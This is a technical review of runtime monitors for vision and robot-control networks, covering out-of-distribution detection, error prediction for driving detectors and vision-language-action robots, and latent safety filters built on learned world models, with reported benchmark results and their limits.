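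Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to the training data and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly across all labels for them. In experiments, it improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar images, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on images of known objects whose appearance had changed. This matters for a vehicle, which should keep recognising pedestrians in light rain. Training that lowers the main function's confidence in changed conditions may improve the check but make the main function worse.

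Another option is to give the network an extra label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra label. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Such a label works if engineers can collect examples that resemble the inputs the network will receive. For driving, they can collect examples of fog and common animals, but not of objects they haven't thought of.

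These proxy scores can still catch many unfamiliar inputs, and Li and colleagues mostly chose tests in which familiar and unfamiliar images were hard to separate. But their results are strong evidence against assuming that a method that does well on one benchmark will do well on others.

### CORE and the discarded features

The 2026 method CORE tries to use features that the classifier computes but ignores in its decision. Yang and colleagues split the features of each input into two parts. One part lies along the weight vector w of the predicted label and determines that label's raw score. The residual is everything else:

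residual r = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

In the invented example, the weights for "car" involve only the first feature, so the car's residual is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the horse's is (0, 0, 5, 0). Yang and colleagues found that the residuals of familiar images with the same label tend to point in a common direction. CORE therefore calculates the average direction for each label in advance, using as few as 13 images per label, and measures the cosine of the angle between that direction and the new residual. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, so the car would get 1 and the horse 0. CORE puts this cosine and the energy on a common scale and combines them into one score. The two signals were only weakly correlated in the tests, so one often detected unfamiliar inputs that the other missed.

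The researchers compared CORE with the 16 existing scores using CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, and ImageNet. They tested each of five networks on eight collections of unfamiliar images. CORE had the highest average AUROC, at 0.849. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance came second with 0.836, and energy alone averaged 0.806. CORE ranked first on all three ImageNet networks and scored at least 0.80 on all five networks, whereas several other methods did worse than guessing on at least one network.

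The AUROC makes CORE look more useful for safety than it is. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, CORE also accepted 59% of unfamiliar ones on average. It was weaker on closely related categories, where the residuals of familiar and unfamiliar images point in similar directions. It also can't recover information that the features lack, so if dogs and cats have the same features, they have the same residuals too. The test images included objects, places, textures and handwritten digits, but no driving dataset.

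### Foundation models as monitors for driving

Missing features can also be taken from another network. Vision foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of images to serve many tasks, so they may compute features that a driving network would discard. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested four families of these models as failure monitors. The monitor passes each camera image through the foundation model and scores the resulting features with a density model fitted to the Cityscapes street images. It needs no access to the main function's internal values, which a supplier may keep secret.

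The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that two of these monitors accepted when they accepted 95% of familiar ones. Both use a normalizing flow as the density model. Grounding DINO is an object detector that takes text prompts, and CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions.

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% |
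| Objects inserted by software | 2% | 43% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Heavy synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night scenes | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

Most of the older scores did far worse on the same street scenes. The energy score, computed from a network that labels every pixel, accepted 97% of the images with real obstacles and had an AUROC of 0.50. A nearest-neighbour score accepted 78%. The exception was GradNorm, a score based on how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. It accepted only 6% of the images with heavy fog, fewer than the CLIP monitor did. It also accepted 43% of those with real obstacles, but 94% of those with inserted objects. Broad training matters as well as network design. A network of the same type as the Grounding DINO model but trained only on ImageNet accepted 44% of the images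 with real obstacles and 53% of those with inserted objects.

The monitors did well on heavy fog and snow but worse on light fog and real rain. Grounding DINO also did well on darkness and new objects. It detected almost all the images with synthetic rain, which puts drops on the lens, but missed a third of the images in which rain had only changed the scene. Keser and colleagues also tested street scenes from India, which differ from Cityscapes in both objects and conditions, and most of the monitors rejected almost all of them.

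Some of this success may have little to do with the hazard. Images from India differ from Cityscapes in camera, scenery and traffic, so a monitor can separate the two collections without detecting anything dangerous. The weather tests with real images are more convincing because Keser and colleagues added clear-weather images from the same source to the familiar data, which makes it harder for the monitor to succeed by recognising the source. They also found the best combination of foundation model and density model by comparing results on these test sets, so its figures are probably somewhat optimistic for new ones. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the monitors would probably miss more unfamiliar images at a rate low enough for a usable car.

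Keser and colleagues tested whether the score helps a main function by taking a pixel-labelling network trained on Cityscapes and running it on the Indian images. The network's average overlap with the correct labels was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor ranked as most familiar. The score is therefore somewhat informative about errors, but rejecting three quarters of the images raised the overlap by only about six percentage points, because the network does not necessarily get unfamiliar images wrong.

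### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Several theorems state when OOD detection is possible in principle. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if some method, given only familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The method must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that no method can do it for all possible pairs. Where the two distributions overlap, the same input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the better decision depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Familiar examples contain no information about this frequency.

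In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the detector can be arbitrarily complex. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and an unfamiliar input could lie in any of them. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps may therefore miss unfamiliar ones, but rejecting them would raise false alarms on new inputs from the familiar distribution.

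Their main positive theorem removes the difficulty by assuming a safety margin. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can learn from familiar examples alone to make as few errors as one likes. The detector draws a ball of radius τ around each training example, accepts any input inside a ball and raises an alarm for the rest. No unfamiliar input can be inside a ball, so the detector never misses one. It raises false alarms on familiar inputs outside the balls, but these become rarer as more examples cover the space.

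The theorem gives no general bound on how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain a fixed number only under further conditions, such as a known limit on the size of the region that familiar inputs occupy. That number can still be enormous. A grid with ten points along each dimension has 1,000 points in three dimensions and 10^100 in a hundred. Image networks often use more than 500 features. Real images occupy only a small part of that space, which is presumably why practical detectors work at all.

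Nobody knows τ for camera images, and its value depends on how one measures distance. In the features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the distance between some dogs and cats was close to zero. The fog results fit the same pattern, since light fog changes an image less than heavy fog does and the monitors missed it more often. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detection method to work everywhere.

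Reducing an image to a single number can also hide a change in the inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, for almost any such score, some different distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores. When several images share a score, how often each one occurs can change without changing how often the score occurs. In the invented example, the car and the horse both have an energy of −6.01, so replacing half of those cars with horses would leave the distribution of energies unchanged.

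More data from operation doesn't remove the limit unless someone labels it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust their threshold using unlabelled inputs. It proves that no such procedure can distinguish the arrival of unfamiliar inputs from an increase in unusual familiar ones if both have the same scores.

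## Predicting the system's own errors

An OOD score measures how unfamiliar an input is, but the miss rate depends on whether the main function is wrong. Engineers can instead train the check to estimate how likely the main function is to be wrong on a given input, whether or not that input is familiar.

### Novelty and error

The table shows how novelty and error can combine for a detector that learned from clear, dry streets in daylight.

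| | Main function right | Main function wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A car ahead on a clear day, detected | A pedestrian half hidden by a parked van, missed |
| Unfamiliar input | Light snow, with every road user detected | A horse on the road, labelled "car" |

A perfect novelty detector would correctly stay silent on the clear day and raise an alarm for the horse. But it would also raise a false alarm in the snow, and it would miss the hidden pedestrian because the training data contain many streets with parked vans.

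Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should therefore judge a monitor by the errors it catches. They are the team that defined residual hazard. Others had built error detectors before them, but had mostly treated errors and novelty as separate problems. Guérin and colleagues regard novelty as a stand-in for error, and often a poor one. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it handles correctly:

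scope of f = all inputs x for which f(x) is the correct answer

A good monitor rejects inputs outside this scope, a task called out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike the training distribution, the scope depends on the particular network and changes when engineers retrain it. The scope is also easier to define. When researchers brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. One can check whether the network classified each photograph correctly, but no step clearly marks where the photographs left the training distribution.

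In their main experiment, the researchers measured how many of a network's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine kinds of threat: three collections of unknown objects, three image changes such as blur, and three adversarial attacks, which deliberately alter an image to cause an error. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they simulated the detector by rejecting all of them. In most of the tests with unknown objects, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. Under image changes and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

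The size of this gap depends on the mixture of images. Suppose a classifier is 93.7% accurate on unaltered photographs and 55.2% accurate on moderately brightened ones. With equal numbers of each, a perfect novelty detector misses 12% of the classifier's errors and raises false alarms on 37% of its correct classifications. If only one photograph in a hundred is brightened, the detector misses 93% of the errors, because nearly all of them now occur on unaltered photographs. Ordinary driving is closer to the second mixture.

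Ranking monitors by how well they detect novelty can also favor the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared six existing monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on whether the target was errors or unfamiliar images. A method that stores ranges of internal values, like the check on the runway detector, caught the most errors but not the most unfamiliar images. The researchers improved a simple version of it by leaving out the training images that the network got wrong, which raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

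Novelty detection still has advantages. It needs no recorded failures, and it can raise an alarm in conditions that nobody has tested, which an engineer may want even if the network is performing correctly. An evaluation that scores alarms by whether the network made an error would count that alarm as false.

Many robots now use vision-language-action (VLA) models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, point out that these models may succeed under unfamiliar conditions, so detecting unfamiliar conditions is not enough to predict failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) adds that some failures come from inconsistent movements without any obvious visual anomaly. In one set of simulated tasks, a robot failed in 17% of attempts under normal conditions, 13% with blue walls, and 77% with dimmer light and recoloured objects.

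### Building an error predictor

An error predictor needs examples of the main function being right and wrong. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built an error predictor for detectors that find vehicles and people in street images. They trained the detector, froze it, and ran it on images it had not learned from, since a detector makes unusually few mistakes on its training data. They then compared its output with the correct boxes and labeled a frame as an error if the detector missed even one object. An object counted as found if a predicted box had the right label and its overlap with the correct box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

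Next, the researchers recorded the output of each of the detector's four processing stages and averaged it over the whole image, which gave four lists of 256 to 2,048 numbers. They trained a small network to predict from these lists whether the frame contained an error. To compensate for the unequal numbers of correct frames and frames with errors, they weighted each error by the number of correct frames divided by the number of errors. The last step is to set an alarm threshold, as for any other score.

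Keser and Knoll tested the predictor with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, and two collections of driving images, KITTI and BDD100K. For comparison, they trained another predictor that used only the detector's confidence scores.

| Detector and images | AUROC, internal signals | Miss rate, internal signals | Miss rate, confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.91 | 21% | 18% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.84 | 20% | 31% |
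| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80 | 13% | 42% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.72 | 3% | 17% |

Internal signals gave a lower miss rate in three of the four cases. AUROC is a bad guide to the miss rate here, since the case with the highest AUROC also has the highest miss rate. The predictor in the last row missed only 3% of the bad frames, but it must have raised an alarm on at least 26% of the good ones, because a lower false-alarm rate would imply an AUROC above its 0.72. Some alarms that counted as false were arguably correct, because the detector had found distant vehicles that the human labellers had overlooked.

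*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* uses a coarser label. The researchers added five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 photographs of German speed signs to create 25 conditions. They measured a sign classifier's accuracy in each condition and labelled every image in that condition accordingly: normal driving for accuracy above 70%, reduced speed for 40% to 70%, and a stop for below 40%. A monitor trained on these labels assigned 92% of the test images to the right class. Because the labels depend on the error rate of the whole condition, the correct output is still normal driving in haze that makes the classifier misread a quarter of the signs. The thresholds are illustrative, and a manufacturer could choose stricter ones.

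An error predictor can also read the features of a separate foundation model, an approach that researchers have tried for person detection.

### The predictor is also fitted to past conditions

An error predictor learns which signals accompanied errors in the recorded data. If those data contain no horses, the fur feature is zero in every frame, and training gives it no useful weight. The predictor then ignores fur for the same reason the classifier does, and wrongly gives a horse about the same low risk as a car.

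The relation between signals and errors can also change. Suppose a predictor has learned that dark images lead to errors, and engineers then retrain the main function on night scenes. Dark images no longer lead to errors, the remaining errors have other causes, and the main function's internal signals may have new meanings. The improved function also makes fewer errors, so the predictor has fewer examples to learn from.

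The existing tests provide little evidence about this weakness. Keser and Knoll evaluated each predictor on images from the same collection as its training images. The speed-sign monitor was tested only on the haze and blur used in its training. Each photograph also appeared 25 times in the monitor's data, and a random split put copies of the same photographs in both the training and test sets.

Even a check whose scores come from a fixed formula has a threshold fitted to past data. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well such thresholds work when a new threat arrives. They used 24 monitors (four scoring methods on two network designs and three image collections) and the same nine kinds of threat as Guérin and colleagues. For each monitor and threat, they chose a threshold on each of four sets of images and measured how well it separated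 the network's errors from its correct answers.

| Images used to choose the threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | Best choice if the threat is unknown |
| Ordinary images and the coming threat | Best overall |
| Ordinary images and the eight other threats | No better than ordinary images alone, and worse on one of two measures |
| Ordinary images and all nine threats | About the same as with the eight others |

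The third row is surprising because preparing for many threats seems like a sensible way to prepare for an unknown one. Dang and colleagues explain the result with an example in which each threat moved the scores differently. Pooling the threats spread out the scores of both correct and wrong answers, and the best threshold for the mixture suited none of the individual threats. The coming threat was also only one of nine in the last set, so its images had little influence.

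The ranking also depends on how engineers define the best threshold. The researchers started with F1, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 trials, it led to a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image. They then tried two remedies, balancing the data and replacing F1 with a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of correct answers accepted. Replacing F1 worked best with ordinary images alone. Knowing the threat in advance still gave better results, but engineers who know a threat would normally add examples of it to the main function's training data, so a monitor is most needed for threats they don't know.

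### Warning signs inside a robot's network

Error prediction over time is easier to study in VLA models because each attempt at a task, called an episode, ends in success or failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* looked for early signs of failure in OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA model with seven billion parameters. The robot attempted five simulated tasks 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of the 100 episodes with unaltered images and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

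The researchers recorded values from one internal layer at every step and fitted a linear formula to separate the steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones. Within the failed episodes with the rectangle, the formula ranked the last 15 steps before failure above earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Ranking steps by how much the robot's planned movements varied under small image changes gave 0.496, no better than guessing. With a shaky camera image instead of the rectangle, the same formula reached only 0.689.

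The 0.972 is not evidence that the formula can predict new failures, because the fitting and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Later steps are also more likely to be close to a failure, so a formula that only measured progress through the task could do well. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of simulated tasks in which every failed episode ran to the time limit, so elapsed time alone identified all the failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. When the researchers compared episodes only up to the length of the shortest one, elapsed time gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

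The OpenVLA formula also gave frequent warnings in normal operation, starting an average of 3.32 per episode when the threshold was set so that 5% of the steps in unaltered episodes exceeded it. Even that figure came from the same episodes used to set the threshold. A program assigned the failure times by simple rules, such as no progress towards the target over 25 steps, and nobody audited them. The study acknowledges these limits and describes its result as separability in hindsight. A further test with altered colours could not measure detection because the robot did not fail in any of the 100 episodes, which is odd, since it had failed 43 times with unaltered images.

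In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used annotated failure times to train a predictor only on the steps before each failure, which improved early detection. They argue that a predictor trained on the whole of a failed episode learns what failure looks like after it has happened. Their procedure also sets a threshold to meet chosen limits on both misses and false alarms. On the tasks used for calibration, both limits held in every experimental run for which the procedure certified a threshold. It did less well on unseen tasks, as one would expect of a check fitted to other tasks. The false-alarm limit held there in only 40% to 86% of the runs with a certified threshold, depending on the setting, though competing methods did much worse, at 0% to 21%.

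### Training on deliberately changed scenes

If a predictor fails in new conditions, engineers can try to create such conditions before deployment. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAFE, an existing method that predicts failure from a VLA model's internal values. It adds distracting objects to the scene and rewords the instructions without changing the task, then runs the robot again and records the new outcomes. It uses these episodes both to train the predictor and to set its threshold.

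The researchers tested it in simulation and on a real robot arm, under changes such as new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over nine threshold settings. The second column shows the score for raising an alarm in every episode.

| Robot model and setting | Constant alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
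| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST had a higher F1 score than SAFE in all four settings. On the real arm with π0, however, both scored lower than a constant alarm, and SAFECAST did so at every threshold setting tested. F1 does not count the successful episodes in which a detector correctly stays silent, so a constant alarm scores well when most episodes fail, even though it would make the robot useless by stopping it every time. SAFECAST's low score with π0 means that it missed many failures, gave many false alarms, or both.

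Rajaprakash and colleagues also report that AUROC rose in every setting, for example from 0.33 to 0.45 for π0 in simulation. These values cover only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reach, and a constant alarm scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so 0.45 does not mean worse than guessing. The improvement was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not for OpenVLA.

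SAFECAST usually did worse when the researchers trained and calibrated it on a wider range of changes, including coloured tabletops, dim light and instructions in the passive voice, than when they used only distracting objects and rewordings. Dang and colleagues found something similar for thresholds, but the explanation here may be simpler. The total amount of training stayed the same, so each kind of change received less of it.

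The method depends on guessing which changes to include in the training episodes. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may get worse under changes unlike those, and that SAFECAST does not restore the formal guarantees of conformal prediction under arbitrary shift. Collecting the episodes also takes time, and the real-arm predictors each learned from fewer than 80.

### Refitting the predictor after each episode

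Jadhav and colleagues let the predictor keep learning during operation. Their method, Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), starts with a small network trained before deployment to predict failure from a VLA model's internal values. The network's hidden layers stay fixed. At each decision of the robot they produce a list z of 130 numbers, which includes the elapsed share of the time limit, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products:

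risk score = θ · z

Only the weights θ change. When episode e ends, the outcome y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and SFF chooses the θ that minimises

sum over all episodes k so far of ρ^(e−k) × (average over decisions in episode k of (y_k − θ · z)²) + a × |θ − θ₀|²

The first part makes the scores in each episode match its outcome. Averaging within an episode prevents long failures from outweighing short successes. The factor ρ, slightly below 1, gives old episodes less weight. The second part pulls θ towards the original weights θ₀ with strength a. The full rule also has a very small penalty on large weights. The solution requires only running totals, so the monitor stores no past episodes.

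A simplified case with a single weight, a = 10 and ρ = 1 shows how the pull works. Suppose a feature equals 1 in every episode after a change. The original weight of 0.2 predicts a 20% risk of failure, but 80% of the episodes now fail. After 10 episodes, the new weight is (8 + 10 × 0.2) / (10 + 10), or 0.5. After 90, it is (72 + 2) / 100, or 0.74. A few outcomes move the prediction only part of the way towards the observed failure rate, which limits the effect of an unlucky run.

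Refitting the weights can correct the order of the scores, which moving the threshold cannot do. In the earlier example, where every score dropped by 0.2 at night, lowering the threshold by 0.2 would fix the check. But suppose that after a change, two failing episodes score 0.3 and 0.4, and two successful ones score 0.5 and 0.6. Any threshold low enough to catch both failures also stops both successes. SFF therefore adjusts the threshold separately, using a rule from adaptive conformal inference that updates it after each successful episode to keep false alarms near a target.

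The real-world test used 434 recorded runs of small robot arms controlled by four VLA models. The researchers fed each recording through its model again to recover the internal values. The monitor began with 15 runs of one task, and the recordings later switched without notice to another task or another version of the model. The table shows the AUROC within each task, based on each run's peak score.

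| VLA model | Runs | Frozen, before switch | Frozen, after switch | SFF, after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Average of the four | 434 | 0.62 | 0.536 | 0.656 |

After the switch, the frozen monitor performed close to chance. With π0 it had been nearly as poor before the switch, so SFF improved a weak monitor there rather than restoring a good one. The switch was also severe. Each task had its own trained version of the VLA model, so the frozen monitor was applied to internal values from a network it had never been fitted to. An operator would usually know about such a switch and could start again with a new monitor. Doing so at exactly the right moment gave a score of 0.613, about 0.04 below SFF.

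SFF needs time to learn after a switch. In the first ten runs, SFF and the frozen monitor both had an AUROC of 0.53. Between the 21st and 30th runs, SFF reached 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. The robot is therefore poorly protected in its first runs after a change, and SFF improves only after some of those runs have failed. Even at its final average AUROC of 0.656, SFF ranks a successful run as riskier than a failed one about a third of the time.

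### Where refitting did not help

Refitting made the ranking worse before the switch, when nothing had changed. In that period, SFF averaged 0.56 on the real runs, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor and 0.68 for the researchers' own version of SAFE. The monitor already fitted the task, so updating it on a few outcomes mostly added noise.

Jadhav and colleagues tested SFF in simulation under changes such as dim light, a displaced camera and worn gripper fingers. SFF ranked failures better than the frozen monitor in four of five test suites, by 0.02 to 0.05. In the fifth, which used a VLA model that the researchers had trained further themselves, SFF scored 0.656 and the frozen monitor 0.663, no clear difference. Error prediction did not always beat novelty detection either. A Mahalanobis distance that used no failure labels scored 0.805 on one suite, compared with 0.748 for SFF, but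 on another it scored 0.663, compared with 0.736 for SFF. How well unfamiliarity predicts failure seems to depend on the task.

Five calibration runs were too few to set a threshold for 10% false alarms on the real runs, so the researchers report only how well SFF's scores rank those runs, without a miss rate or false-alarm rate. In simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed near the 10% target except when two changes came at once, which raised it to 19–37%. The researchers have not yet run SFF on a live robot.

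Refitting also requires knowing how each episode ended. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of the outcomes, the ranking got worse in every simulated suite and on the real runs. Withholding half of the outcomes did little harm in simulation but lowered the AUROC by 0.06 on the real runs, which had fewer outcomes to start with. If an alarm stops the robot, it is also impossible to know whether the episode would have failed, although this made little difference in a simulated test that stopped the robot at half of its alarms. Outcomes are easier to obtain for a robot arm that either stacks a block or drops it than for a car's pedestrian detector, whose misses often go unnoticed. A car would need another source of labels before its monitor could learn this way.

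## Safety filters built on learned world models

An error predictor only raises an alarm, but a safety filter must also choose a replacement action while one can still help. A robot arm pushing against a stack of blocks needs to stop before the blocks tip, when the camera image still looks normal. The filter must therefore predict the outcome of an action. Few people could write down the physics of tasks such as pouring or stacking, so researchers train a network, called a world model, on recordings of the robot to predict outcomes. A filter built on a world model inherits its mistakes, including those in situations missing from the recordings.

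### From a camera image to an override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the latent safety filter. An encoder first compresses the current camera images into a latent state z, a list of numbers (544 of them in one experiment). The world model takes z and the action that the robot's control software proposes, and predicts the next latent state z′. A value function V then assigns z′ a number that estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure from there. The last step compares this number with a threshold δ:

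executed action = the proposed action if V(z′) > δ, otherwise the fallback action

The fallback action comes from a second controller trained only to keep V as high as possible. In theory the margin δ can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 on a real robot. Such a margin allows for numerical errors and delays.

To train V, the researchers first need a definition of failure. They label recorded images as safe or failed and train a classifier ℓ on the latent states, with ℓ(z) positive for safe states and negative for failures. This classifier only recognises a failure that has already happened. V has to drop earlier, and the safety Bellman equation defines when:

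V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over all actions a of V(z′) }

The term ℓ(z) describes the present, and the maximum describes the best future that the robot can still reach, since z′ depends on the action a. Taking the minimum of the two makes V negative if the robot has already failed or if no action can prevent it from failing.

An invented example with a single block shows how this works.

| State of the block | ℓ | Next state | V |
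|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | −1 | Fallen | −1 |
| Tipping | 1 | Fallen, whatever the robot does | min{1, −1} = −1 |
| Upright | 1 | Upright if the robot waits, tipping if it pushes | min{1, max(1, −1)} = 1 |

The tipping block has not fallen, so ℓ is still 1, but V is already −1. If the control software selects a push while the block is upright, the predicted next state has a V of −1, so the filter makes the robot wait. In a simulated test by Nakamura and colleagues, an arm knocked over two blocks. V was negative from step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, when they lay on the table.

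With hundreds of numbers in z, nobody can solve the equation exactly. The researchers approximate it by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and they use a slightly different form:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over all actions a of V(z′) }

The factor γ, just below 1, gives the distant future a little less weight, which ensures that the equation has a single solution. If the world model predicts several possible next states, V(z′) is an average over them. All the trial and error takes place on predicted states, so the robot does not have to cause new accidents, but training also never compares V with what the actions would do in reality.

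The filter works well when the recordings cover the task. Nakamura and colleagues trained one on images from 2,000 random drives of a simulated car, for which they could compute which states were unsafe. From their figures, the filter missed 1.4% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the safe ones. On a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, a filter reduced the number of runs with spills by 63.6%, although sweets still spilled in about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs.

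The researchers point out that the robot can only try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". When they removed all right turns from the car's training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. That gap caused false alarms, but other gaps cause the filter to miss unsafe states.

### A car that jumps to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a miss of this kind. A simulated car has to avoid a round area and a rectangular one, but the training data contain no drives into the rectangle. When the world model predicted such a drive, the car reached the rectangle and then appeared somewhere safe in the next predicted image. V rates the predicted states, so it stays high, and the filter lets the car drive on.

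The world model predicts a next state for any action, including actions unlike those in its training data. Because it learned from ordinary drives, it tends to predict states that look like part of an ordinary drive. An unfamiliarity score based only on the latent state misses these cases, because the state is familiar and only the transition to it is unusual. In a test where the training data contained only safe drives, a filter with such a score missed 44% of the unsafe states. Scoring the state together with the action reduced this to 13%.

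### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues' own method, UNISafe, uses an ensemble of small networks, five in the robot experiments, that each learn to predict the next latent state. It measures their disagreement u with the same formula as for an ensemble of classifiers, but with a type of entropy that is easy to compute for bell curves. UNISafe adds u to the latent state and changes the definition of failure:

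new ℓ = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the second term is negative, so strong disagreement counts as a failure even if the predicted state looks safe. V also drops in states from which the robot cannot avoid a high-disagreement transition, and the fallback controller learns to stay where the ensemble agrees. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on held-out familiar runs. This limits false alarms on familiar runs, but not how many dangerous transitions the filter misses.

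In the car test, the filter with this ensemble missed 5% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 increased this to 57%.

They also tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 random starting positions. The last row uses a simpler measure of disagreement, which also counts randomness that no amount of data would remove.

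| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, simpler measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures compared with no filter, but it overrode the controller about five times as often as the plain filter, and 8% of attempts ran out of time. The simpler measure led to slightly fewer failures but many more unfinished tasks. The 20% can also include attempts in which the filter intervened but the fallback action failed, so it is not a miss rate.

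Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition is familiar. The ensemble is also separate from the world model, so agreement among its members is only indirect evidence about the model the filter uses.

### Predictions that drift back to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined how well ensemble disagreement tracks a world model's error over many steps. They trained world models of the same general type as UNISafe's on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with five training runs per task. They added a network that recovers the body's position from the latent state. This let them predict 50 steps ahead with the model, carry out the same actions in the simulator, and measure the distance between the body's predicted and true positions.

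The prediction error grew steadily from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement among the ensemble members stayed low throughout predictions that began in familiar states. It started high in predictions from unfamiliar states but soon fell to the same low level, while the predictions remained wrong. Berger and colleagues explain this by an attractor effect, in which predicted states move towards regions with plenty of training data, where the ensemble members agree. In a model that predicts positions and speeds directly, without a latent state, errors made the predictions unstable, and disagreement rose with the errors.

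The world models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, probably because the familiar regions are those where the trained controller does well. Berger and colleagues did not test safety filters, but V learns from the same kind of prediction, so it could be too high for the same reason. They suspect that a better measure of uncertainty alone will not solve the problem.

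For UNISafe, the drift from unfamiliar states may do limited harm. Under the Bellman equation, V depends on the worst moment of a predicted future, so a single early spike above ε lowers it. The slow growth of error from familiar states is more worrying because it produces no spike. The study may understate the problem, since Berger and colleagues selected unfamiliar states by their high disagreement, which excludes any on which the ensemble agreed from the start.

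### Checking the value function against itself

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) argue that UNISafe can be too cautious because it keeps the robot out of unfamiliar regions even if they are safe. Their method, ACoFi, leaves V unchanged and adjusts the threshold during operation. Before each action, the filter estimates how safe the action is. After the next image arrives, it uses the Bellman equation to update the estimate for that action. The score is the amount by which the first estimate exceeds the updated one, or zero if it is lower. For example, if the first estimate is 0.6 and the updated one is 0.4, the score is 0.2.

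When recent scores are large, ACoFi requires a higher safety value before it allows an action. It adapts this margin so that, in the long run, the score exceeds it in at most a chosen fraction α of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It covers errors in the learned safety value and does not limit collisions.

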